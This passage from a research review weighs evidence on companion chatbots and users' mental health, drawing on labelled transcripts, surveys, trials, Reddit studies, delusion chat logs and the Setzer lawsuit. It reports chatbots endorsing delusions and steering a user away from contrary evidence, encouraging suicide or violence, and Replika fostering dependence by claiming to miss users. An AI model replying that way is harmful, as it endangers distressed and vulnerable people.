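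These scores show that many of the donors were unwell, which chat logs alone could not establish. But people who scored high on one questionnaire nearly always scored high on the other, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a companion responds differently to depression than to anxiety.

### Five kinds of message and seven kinds of reply

Gemini 3 Flash labelled every turn, using up to four earlier turns as context. It sorted users' messages into five types:

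| User's message | What it covers | Share of user messages |
|---|---|---|
| External distress | Distress with an outside cause, such as a lost job or a dead pet | 18.9% |
| Internal distress | Hopelessness, anxiety or guilt with no outside cause | 5.4% |
| Help-seeking | Asking for help with a personal problem, or accepting it | 7.0% |
| Belief | A sincere general claim, for example that people have become selfish | 2.2% |
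| None of these | Small talk, factual questions, hobbies, role-play | 66.6% |

It sorted the chatbots' replies into seven:

| Reply | What it covers | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary, pushback or referral | Refusing, disagreeing, or pointing to outside help | 2.1% |
| Relational caring | "I'm here for you" | 6.3% |
| Practical support | Advice, options or exercises | 15.2% |
| Follow-up question | Asking the user to say more or reflect | 18.2% |
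| Emotional validation | Affirming the user's feelings and nothing else | 10.6% |
| Belief agreement | Endorsing the user's view of the world | 1.9% |
| Other | Small talk, role-play or a missed cue | 45.7% |

The study's message categories do not measure severity. Suicidal thoughts and ordinary sadness both count as internal distress, so the study has no separate result for suicidal users. The reply categories also do not separate good replies from bad ones. Replika's assurance that a simulated user needed nobody else would probably count as relational caring. If a user complains about a partner and the chatbot takes the user's side, the reply counts as emotional validation, because belief agreement covers only broad views about life or society. Much of what other researchers call sycophancy is therefore counted as emotional validation.

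Gemini's labels were fairly reliable overall. Two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges by hand, and Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But it found only 29 to 34 percent of the replies they labelled as a boundary, pushback or referral. When it used that label, it was right at least 85 percent of the time. If the same error rates apply to all the conversations, the real share of such replies was about 6 percent, rather than the 2.1 percent that Gemini labelled. Gemini also missed more than half of the replies that agreed with a user's belief. The study is therefore weakest on the two categories that matter most for judging whether a chatbot challenges its users.

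### Estimating the probability of each reply

The simplest way to describe how a chatbot tends to respond is to count its replies. If users express internal distress 100 times and the chatbot responds with a question 40 times, the estimated probability of a question is 40 percent. Chu and colleagues used a more elaborate method, inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer chooses what to reward and a program learns to behave accordingly. In the inverse method, researchers start with the behaviour and look for rewards that would explain it.

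With five types of message and seven types of reply, there are 35 pairings, and each gets its own reward. The method also estimates from the transcripts what users tend to write next, for example how often a distressed user is still distressed after getting advice. It then calculates a value, Q, for giving reply a when the user's message is of type s:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + 0.95\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

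R is the reward for the pairing. P is the probability that the user's next message will be of type s′, and V combines the values of all the replies the chatbot could give to that message. The 0.95 makes later turns count slightly less. The probability of each reply follows from its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

The sum at the bottom runs over all seven replies, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that after internal distress a question has a value of 2, advice has a value of 1 and the other five replies have a value of 0. The chatbot would ask a question 49 percent of the time, give advice 18 percent of the time and give each of the others about 7 percent of the time. A computer adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the transcripts. The rewards only summarise behaviour and are not evidence of what Replika's or Character.AI's developers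 trained their models to do.

Overall, this method gives nearly the same results as counting. Chu and colleagues used both to predict replies in conversations they had held back. The probabilities the two methods gave to the actual replies differed on average by at most about 2 percent of their value, and counting did very slightly better for GPT-4.1. The more elaborate method helped mainly when there was little data, as with Character.AI's replies to beliefs, which provided only 32 turns to learn from.

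Taking the chatbot's previous reply into account made a much bigger difference. A model that did so picked the right type of reply 5 to 18 percentage points more often. A table of counts would therefore show most of these tendencies, so the paper's claim that ordinary audits can't detect them is too strong.

### Advice from GPT-4.1, questions from Replika

All three chatbots mostly gave practical support when users asked for help, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbots differed more when users expressed distress without asking for anything.

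GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. When users expressed internal distress, it was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika, and both differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When users stated a belief, GPT-4.1 agreed several times as often as in other situations, although its most common response was still to ask a question.

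Replika was most likely to reply to both kinds of distress with a follow-up question. After internal distress, it asked one 22 percentage points more often than Character.AI, but that difference was not statistically significant after the correction. It also asked one 13 points more often than GPT-4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The "follow-up question" label does not separate good questions from bad ones, such as the one Replika asked when a simulated user wanted to re-enact her trauma.

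Character.AI had no dominant reply to internal distress. Compared with GPT-4.1, it was 17 percentage points more likely not to address the distress and 11 points more likely to only affirm the user's feelings. This pattern may not describe any individual character, because the donated transcripts involved 112 of them. If one character always gives advice and another always offers comfort, the average shows no dominant reply even though each character has one. Replies did vary more between conversations on Character.AI than on the other two.

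Chu and colleagues also had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the boundary, pushback and referral replies into finer types. It labeled about 17 of Replika's roughly 13,000 replies as pointing users to outside help, compared with about 73 of GPT-4.1's roughly 7,000. Both counts are too low because Gemini had missed most replies of this kind. Nobody counted the users who needed a referral, so the number there should have been is unknown. Still, Replika seems to have mentioned outside help much less often than GPT-4.1.

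### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

Only the Study Bot conversations were regular enough to show change over time. Each week, GPT-4.1 became 8.3 percentage points less likely to respond to internal distress with a question, and 6.5 points less likely to do so for external distress. It also became 3.7 points more likely each week to respond to internal distress with a boundary, pushback or referral. Across all messages, setting limits accounted for 55 percent of the growth in this category, referrals for 37 percent and disagreeing with the user for 8 percent. This breakdown is rough because there were only 21 replies in the category in the first week.

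The researchers checked whether the users, rather than the chatbot, had changed. The mix of distress, requests and small talk stayed about the same, and adjusting for it barely altered the fall in questions. When Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled all the GPT-4.1 conversations, its labels showed a similar rise in limits, pushback and referrals, from 2.9 to 6.0 percent of replies. A separate analysis of simple counts, adjusted for differences between participants, confirmed the fall in questions after external distress. The fall after internal distress, the paper's most striking figure, is less certain because it was smaller in this analysis and could have been due to chance.

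Chu and colleagues interpret the change as gradual disengagement from users' distress. But by the fourth week, GPT-4.1 had the text of up to three earlier conversations, so it may have needed to ask less about users' situations. Running the same conversations with and without the earlier sessions would show which explanation is right. It is also unclear whether the increase in limits and referrals was bad for users, since clinicians disagree about when a chatbot should refer someone to other help.

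Hengesbach and Winters's test found the opposite change, with two Character.AI characters growing less cautious about stopping an antidepressant. But their tester kept pressing for approval, and most of the Study Bot's users presumably did not. It is unknown whether Replika or Character.AI changes in either direction over weeks of ordinary use.

### Users with more severe symptoms

When users with high symptom scores expressed external distress, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask them a question than it was with other users. Replika, by contrast, was 26 points more likely to ask high-symptom users a question after internal distress and 13 points less likely to endorse their beliefs. Character.AI's replies to distress did not clearly differ between the two groups. None of the chatbots had access to the questionnaires, so any real difference must come from what these users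 wrote.

Chu and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They compared users by symptoms, attachment to the chatbot, age, sex and topic of conversation, which produced 518 comparisons with enough data to test. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 26 would look significant by chance alone, so they applied two corrections. One limits the share of false alarms among the positive results. GPT-4.1's drop in questions and Replika's drop in agreement remained significant after that correction, but Replika's increase in questions did not.

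The strictest correction limits the risk of even one false alarm, and only five results survived it. All five concern the topic of conversation and none concerns symptoms:

- In emotional conversations, GPT-4.1 gave fewer "other" replies both to external distress and to ordinary messages, and more caring replies to ordinary messages, than it did in casual chat.
- In personal conversations, Character.AI gave less advice in reply to ordinary messages, and more "other" replies, than it did in conversations about coding.

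These results are solid but unsurprising, because we would expect a chatbot to give less practical advice to someone talking about loneliness than to someone debugging a program.

A much larger study of a general assistant also suggests that replies depend little on how ill the user is. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada. A quarter scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without the question about suicide and self-harm. These users disclosed more than the others and sought support about twice as often. But in conversations about health or mental health, ChatGPT directed them to professionals at almost the same rate as everyone else (16.9 percent compared with 16.0 percent).

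ChatGPT also seemed to agree slightly more uncritically with users who had more symptoms, but this difference was not robust once Sehgal and colleagues controlled for the topic, the model and other factors. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and nobody checked them against human judgement. The histories also span many versions of ChatGPT. Even so, the near-equal referral rates point to a real limitation, because a chatbot that assesses each message separately may not detect that the same person has come back in distress every month.

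### Exchanges that users chose to post

Before researchers had chat histories donated by users, they relied on screenshots that users posted on Reddit. These collections hold tens of thousands of short excerpts, including some in which chatbots clearly failed suicidal users. But people post what they find funny, shocking or touching, so researchers can't tell from the screenshots how often such failures happen.

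An earlier study with the same lead author, *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), used 39,554 conversations extracted from screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 on forums about Character.AI, Replika, Chai and similar apps. The typical screenshot showed five turns. A moderation program flagged a user's message for self-harm within the first four turns in 164 conversations, or about 0.4 percent. It flagged sexual, violent and harassing messages from users in more than 1,200 conversations per category.

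In one of the self-harm conversations, a user wrote that nobody would miss them and that they would try to end their life that night. The chatbot replied, "Goodbye". The chatbots generally responded differently to self-harm than to other flagged messages. They played along with 60 to 70 percent of sexual and violent messages, but they answered about 12 percent of self-harm messages with a polite refusal and about 27 percent with an incoherent reply or none.

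These figures are rough. The researchers took their categories from work on how chatbots handle harassment, so there was no category for asking about suicidal thoughts or suggesting a helpline. GPT-4.1, which did the sorting, matched human labels only 61 percent of the time.

*Illusions of Intimacy* also reports that the chatbots mirrored users' emotions. When a user's message was sad, the reply tended to contain more sadness than usual, which the paper describes as escalation. But a sympathetic reply to bad news naturally contains sad words, and an emotion classifier can't distinguish sympathy from encouragement to despair.

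*The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, published in 2025, built its classification of harms from 35,390 Replika excerpts and posts on Reddit. These date from 2017 to 2023, so some are older than today's large language models. The study labelled 29.3 percent of them harmful, which may be too high even for this sample. Two researchers labelled 22.7 percent of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts harmful, while GPT-4o labelled about 30 percent of the rest harmful.

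Self-harm and suicide made up 304 excerpts, or 2.9 percent of the harmful cases, which also included insults and unwanted sexual advances. In one, a user disclosed a plan to die the next day and Replika answered, "just do your best, it'll all work out!" The paper calls Replika an "enabler" in cases like this, where the user raises something harmful and the chatbot encourages it or fails to object. The percentage does not show how often Replika failed suicidal users, because the researchers did not count the disclosures it handled well.

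A more common problem, which the paper calls disregard, made up 13.2 percent of the harmful cases. When a parent told Replika that their daughter was being bullied, it replied that it was Monday. Another user wanted to talk about their feelings, and Replika said it would rather not. These replies are very different from the warm, agreeable ones that did most of the harm in the tests with simulated users. Replika's older models were probably clumsier, but users' choices about what to post would also produce this difference. Users have a reason to complain when their companion changes the subject, but they may be pleased and post nothing when it admires their plan to skip meals.

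*Illusions of Intimacy* found that humour and entertainment was the most common theme in Reddit comments on conversations with harmful chatbot replies. Such reactions give people a reason to provoke a chatbot into saying something outrageous, and an outside reader can't easily tell a joke about dying from a real disclosure. The two Reddit studies acknowledge that their samples are skewed, and *Illusions of Intimacy* calls for full chat histories volunteered by users.

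Reddit posts probably contain too many spectacular failures. Donated histories reduce this problem because people hand over dull conversations along with dramatic ones. However, they may contain too few of the most private disclosures, since someone who is ashamed of a conversation about suicide or food may leave it out even for 15 dollars.

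## Benefit and harm reported by companion users themselves

Donated transcripts show what a companion wrote, but seldom what happened to the user afterwards. The most direct way to learn that is to ask users. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2021 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3 percent) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Supporters of companion chatbots often cite this result, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

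### Thirty students who credited Replika

The researchers emailed people chosen at random from a list of Replika users. Respondents had to be students aged 18 or older who had used the app for more than a month. They received a $20 gift card for a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes. About three-quarters lived in the United States. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI paid for the work, according to Maples, Cerit and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2024).

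Two standard questionnaires measured loneliness and perceived support from other people. Ninety percent of the students were lonely, including 43 percent who were severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90 percent reported medium to high support.

The researchers asked the students thirteen open questions about what was happening in their lives, what they believed Replika was, how connected they felt to it, and what they thought had resulted from using it. One question was about how Replika had affected their relationships with people. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds of benefit, and a student could report several.

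| Reported benefit | Share of students |
|---|---|
| A friend who was always available, did not judge or was good to talk to | 49.8% |
| Changes in behaviour or thinking, such as coping better with stress | 23.6% |
| Help resembling therapy | 18.1% |
| Not attempting suicide | 3.0% |
| None of these | 36.7% |

Complaints were rare. One student felt dependent on Replika, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five objected that paid upgrades could make its support unaffordable.

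The 30 students were no lonelier than the rest and felt about as well supported, but 23 percent of them mentioned feeling depressed, compared with 6 percent of the others. The paper is inconsistent about what these 30 students claimed. The abstract says Replika halted their suicidal ideation, while the results section says it stopped them from attempting suicide. These are different benefits, because people can keep having suicidal thoughts without acting on them.

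Replika also worked differently in 2021, when it combined a language model with scripts that clinical psychologists had helped write. It immediately referred users to a crisis line if they used certain words about suicide, depression or abuse. Those safeguards may explain some of the benefit users reported. The later version that Juneja and Lomidze tested apparently never referred its simulated depressed users to a crisis service.

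### What the students' accounts can establish

The 30 accounts are good evidence that some suicidal students felt Replika had helped them. They can't show how many attempts it prevented, because nobody knows what these students would have done without it. Suicidal crises often pass, and someone who was talking to Replika when theirs passed would naturally credit it. A comparison group of equally suicidal students who didn't use Replika would show how many made no attempt without it.

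The 3 percent is also a share of all the students surveyed, when the relevant group is those who had been suicidal while using the app. The survey did not count that group. The 30 students who credited Replika with saving their lives would be half of it if it numbered 60, but a tenth if it numbered 300. The 30 may be an undercount, since others could have had the same experience and not mentioned it. But the survey could not include anyone who had died, and it excluded people who had stopped using Replika within a month, perhaps after a bad reply.

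Maples and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and say their positive findings need further study. Smith and colleagues note that most studies of chatbot companionship have used small convenience samples or current users who chose to take part.

### Comfort and dependence on a Replika forum

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, reported less favourable findings about nearly the same product. They analysed 582 posts about mental health that 500 users had written on Replika's Reddit forum between June 2017 and April 2021. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some posts containing both. Like other Reddit collections, these posts can't show how often Replika does harm.

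Several suicidal users wrote that talking to Replika had helped them, and one called it a "lifeline". They valued the companionship, especially if they had nobody else, and few credited its mental health exercises.

The same companionship led some users into what the paper calls emotional dependence, an excessive attachment that persists even when it causes distress. Replika told users that it was lonely and missed them. One user felt guilty about neglecting it and imagined it waiting by the phone. When another said they planned to delete it, Replika "began to cry". These users put Replika's needs before their own, as people do when they depend too much on a human partner, even though Replika had no needs.

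Replika also failed some people in crisis. When one user asked whether it would be good if they killed themselves, it answered, "it would, yes." Another user, who was about to self-harm and had no "real people" to talk to, wrote that Replika's unhelpful replies were making things worse.

Some of the distress came from a change to the service rather than from any particular reply. In late 2020, the company moved several free features into its paid subscription. Users who couldn't afford the subscription described losing a friend or partner, and some mentioned self-harm or suicidal feelings.

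### A bad reply and a worse outcome

A reply's effect on the user doesn't always match its quality. Some of the forum's users found Replika's harmful replies funny. A chatbot's suggestion to call a crisis line didn't help the adults in Zuromski and colleagues' review who never called. A user can even get worse while every reply looks acceptable, for instance if pleasant conversations gradually replace time with friends.

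The rates of harmful responses in earlier sections can't be converted into numbers of people harmed, and a user's gratitude doesn't prove that the replies were safe. To find out whether companions help or harm people, researchers have to measure how users are doing, preferably after randomly assigning who gets a companion.

### Randomised trials

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their social lives, among the 155 who finished. Replika wasn't especially habit-forming. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22 percent of Replika users had kept using it after the trial,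 while 62 percent of word-game players had kept playing.

The researchers also compared two groups of Replika users. The 31 users in the more vulnerable group had more mental health conditions, greater loneliness and lower self-esteem than the other 47. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their relationships, but the researchers did not compare changes in symptoms between the two groups.

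This trial is weak evidence that companions are harmless. It had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of nearly half a standard deviation. More importantly, the researchers asked participants not to disclose sensitive information to Replika, so the trial tested daily small talk much more than confiding in a companion.

In a trial, 296 first-term university students each spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

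*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial comparing AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking version made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this benefit faded with repeated use. This version did not improve scores on standard measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being. The trial did not use Replika or Character.AI, so it is better evidence about the effects of a companion's manner than about those apps.

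Temporary relief is fairly well supported. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found signs of it in reviews of companion apps and then in an experiment. The evidence for lasting relief is much weaker. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes the main exception, a study in which Replika users were less lonely and less socially anxious than a control group after one, three and five months. The control group had access to counselling and extra attention from teachers, which strengthens the result. But participants presumably knew which group they were in, and both outcomes were self-reported. This one positive result doesn't outweigh the trials that found no lasting benefit, although those trials were much shorter.

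Another large trial used ChatGPT, a general assistant. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people talked to it for four weeks, some about personal topics to imitate companion use. Guingrich and Graziano report that participants became less lonely but socialised less, and that those who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. All these effects were small. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the longer conversations.

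Purpose-built mental health chatbots have better evidence of benefit than companions do. ReachMD describes a trial that randomly assigned 995 distressed students to a conversational AI programme, group therapy or a waiting list. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports that the AI programme helped reduce both. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, found no reliable evidence that the app's effects depended on users' initial mental health. These results may not apply to companions, which don't deliver a treatment programme.

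### Following users for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries four times over a year. Participants chose how much to use chatbots. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and increased use in turn predicted greater isolation. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

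The evidence that chatbots increased loneliness depends on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, disconnected people still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not predict further loss of connection. Folk and Dunn rightly call their analysis exploratory.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively, disclosed more or treated them more as companions tended to continue doing so, and continued use was associated with lower well-being. These indirect associations were tiny, with each standard deviation of earlier use corresponding to well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Earlier use had no other significant association with later well-being.

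The paper attributes the lower well-being mainly to spending less time with other people in person. However, the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as well-being. People who were already unhappy may have withdrawn from their friends and talked to Character.AI instead. The dropout rate of 63 percent adds to the uncertainty, especially since heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but only for differences they had measured or could model.

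An earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues found a much larger difference. Those who used it primarily for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being, and the gap was wider among those who disclosed more. More intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents the survey as evidence that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that. People in distress have more to disclose, so distress may explain both the disclosures and the low scores.

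### Before and after joining a Replika forum

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sought stronger evidence of cause and effect without running a trial. They identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared on a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress beforehand but posted about other subjects.

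The estimated effect is the change among Replika users minus the change among the matched users. For example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 4 to 6 percent among Replika users and from 4 to 5 percent among the matched users, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The table gives the estimates for four kinds of language, in percentage points.

| Language in posts | Compared with general assistant users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
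|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

The increases are small in absolute terms but consistent, and the comparison with users of general assistants suggests that they aren't just a result of starting to use AI. Still, software measured these changes from what people wrote, and nobody diagnosed the users. Someone who joins a Replika forum also has a new place to discuss loneliness, and may write about it more without feeling any lonelier.

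Matching also can't rule out a sudden event, such as a partner leaving, that may lead someone both to download Replika and to become depressed. Changes to the app are another possible explanation, since Laestadius and colleagues found more distraught posts after every major update. Such changes would affect only the Replika group.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. This also fairly summarizes the surveys. But hardly any of this research has followed people with depression or anxiety separately, so it doesn't show that companions are safe for them.

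### People who would tell nobody else

Supporters of companion chatbots argue that critics compare them with the wrong alternative, because even a mediocre listener might be better than none for someone who would otherwise tell nobody. Maples and colleagues point out that two-thirds of people with a known mental disorder never seek professional help, and that many students hide suicidal thoughts for fear of stigma. A companion is available at any hour, costs less than therapy and won't gossip or look shocked. One student valued "just having someone to talk to who won't judge me."

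Users' reasons for starting support this argument. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users started using it to relieve loneliness, often because they had few chances to meet people or were very socially anxious. Others wanted help with depression or panic attacks. Laestadius and colleagues also found that lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they tried Replika.

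Critics reply that the same features can delay human help. Laestadius told Scientific American that having one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries "an incredible risk of dependency". Someone who can get comfort at once has less reason to call a friend or wait for a therapist. A companion that never judges may not tell a user that their drinking has become serious. A harmful reply or a sudden change to the app is also more dangerous for someone with no other support, because nobody else is there to notice.

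More students said Replika had encouraged their relationships with people than said it had displaced them. Among the 30 who credited Replika with preventing suicide, 37 percent reported encouragement and 13 percent reported displacement. Among the other students, the figures were 23 and 8 percent. Many students in both groups mentioned neither effect, and people may not notice a friendship fading.

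But nine in ten of these students felt at least moderately supported, so most were not the isolated people in the supporters' argument. The 30 were also more likely than the others to seek guidance from academic counsellors. Their experience suggests that a companion can work alongside human support, but it is much weaker evidence about people who have no such support.

The claim that companion chatbots delay treatment is just as poorly tested. The year-long studies measured loneliness, well-being or time spent with others, but not how soon users saw a doctor or therapist. Someone who spends less time with friends may still book an appointment, perhaps after rehearsing with a chatbot what to say.

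## Chat logs and court records of people who came to harm

Evidence about users who died or became delusional comes mostly from lawsuits and from chat logs that the users or their families handed over. These records show a chatbot's replies in far more detail than surveys do, but researchers and courts have them only because someone came to harm.

### Nineteen people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The logs come mainly from ChatGPT, a general assistant, and none is known to come from a companion app. Logs that don't identify the model make up about 6 percent of the total. In the rest, 81.0 percent of messages involved GPT-4o and 11.8 percent involved GPT-5.

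Some users volunteered through a survey that was open from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions, so every user in the sample had signs of delusional thinking. The researchers had no official diagnoses for the users, and only four users gave their age and sex.

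Nine of the logs involve pseudoscientific theories and nine involve the idea that the AI is sentient. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another had the chatbot play a character from a screenplay they were writing together and fell in love with it. One user, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

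### How the researchers labelled the messages

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 53 labels, which they later cut to 28. The labels cover flattery, attachment, delusions, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each label fitted every message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. Most labels were applied at a score of 7 or higher, but those about self-harm and violence required at least a 9.

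To check Gemini's labels, three researchers rated each of 560 messages, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 77.9 percent. Its errors were mostly false positives. It applied the label being checked to 299 messages, of which the researchers confirmed 183, and it missed eight others that should have had the label.

On average, 15.5 percent of a user's messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 percent of its messages. These are averages of the 19 users' individual rates, so the user who supplied 31 percent of all the messages counts no more than any other. The sentience figure is more reliable, because the researchers confirmed 13 of the 14 sentience labels they checked but only eight of the 12 labels for users' delusions.

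The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4 percent of their messages, nearly twice the rate for users. This doesn't show that they led users into delusions, because chatbots tend to write longer messages, which have more room for a delusional statement. In some logs, though, the chatbot clearly did more than agree. One user showed it articles and other people's accounts that contradicted the user's beliefs about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. This log appears to show a chatbot changing a real person's beliefs, which SIM-VAIL could not show because its users were simulated.

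Many of these users had turned a general assistant into a companion. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, partly because romantic messages cluster in the same conversations. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point. Moore and colleagues suggest that romantic messages may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot also have more reason to stay.

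### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Because these messages were sensitive, two researchers read every one that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence towards others. The table shows how often the chatbot gave each kind of reply within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's reply | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
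|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or, for self-harm, pointed to outside help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The last row corresponds to about seven of the 69 suicidal messages and 28 of the 82 violent ones. At one point the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement of violence instead of a third. This is probably a mix-up, because the chatbot discouraged violence in almost exactly 17 percent of cases.

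In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, carry it out with her.

The percentages are much less certain. The researchers checked ten messages that Gemini had labelled as assisting self-harm and ten it had labelled as assisting violence, and confirmed three in each group. The labels may be more accurate for replies that come straight after a suicidal message, because the context makes their meaning clearer. One bad reply can also count more than once if the user sent two or three alarming messages in a row before it.

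A few people also account for much of the data. Only three of the 19 users sent more than four suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four violent ones. The finding that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases may come largely from one or two long crises. Still, the chatbots handled violence worse than suicide, as they did in the simulations that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built from reported cases.

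### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who used Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. His death is the best-known one linked to a companion chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, described his conversations to a US Senate subcommittee, and her account is the main source for what he told the chatbot.

Garcia (2025) says in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* that chatbots engaged her son in sexual role-play and presented themselves as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. He told one of them he was having suicidal thoughts. She says it never told him it wasn't human or that he should talk to a person who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. On his last night, he asked the character what it would say if he came home to it right now, and it answered, "Please do, my sweet king."

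Setzer's meaning is clear to a reader who knows what happened next. The model may have been continuing a love story in which the hero comes home. But Setzer had already disclosed suicidal thoughts, so a chatbot that kept track of them should have asked what he meant. Two of the companions Clark tested failed in the same way when a fictional girl spoke of joining them in eternity.

Garcia's testimony covers only part of the record. She told the Senate that she had not been allowed to see other messages her son sent in his final minutes, because the company claimed they were trade secrets. Her lawyers have read those messages.

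Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders, Google and Google's parent company in October 2024. She alleged that the app was a defective product that had caused her son's death, and that its makers had used deceptive trade practices. One alleged defect was that the characters seemed human, which led her son to read too much meaning into their words. She sued Google because it had allegedly supplied technology and computing infrastructure for the app.

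All the defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred her claims, and that the app was not legally a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In a statement quoted on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website, Character Technologies said it cared deeply about users' safety and aimed to provide a space that was "engaging and safe".

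In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in the lawsuit over Setzer's death to proceed. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and removed Google's parent company from the case. At this stage, a US court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death.

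Judge Conway wrote in her order that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of the company's language models is speech. This was more cautious than the Courthouse News report, which said she had found that the models are not speech. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court dockets published by an app maker, says she limited this to the current stage of the case. She also treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as a lack of age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it. Her order left open whether a company can be liable for what a character says to a suicidal user.

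The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Moen reports that the plaintiffs dismissed the case on October 15, 2026, and cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are not on the docket. No jury heard the evidence, and no court ruled on what the chatbot's replies contributed to the death.

### Sophie Rottenberg

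Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She was seeing a human therapist and had close friends and a family who knew she was unwell, but she told only ChatGPT that she was suicidal. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and she had set it up as a therapist called Harry using instructions she found on Reddit. Published accounts don't say which version she used. Her family learned of the conversations about six months later, when her best friend looked through her laptop.

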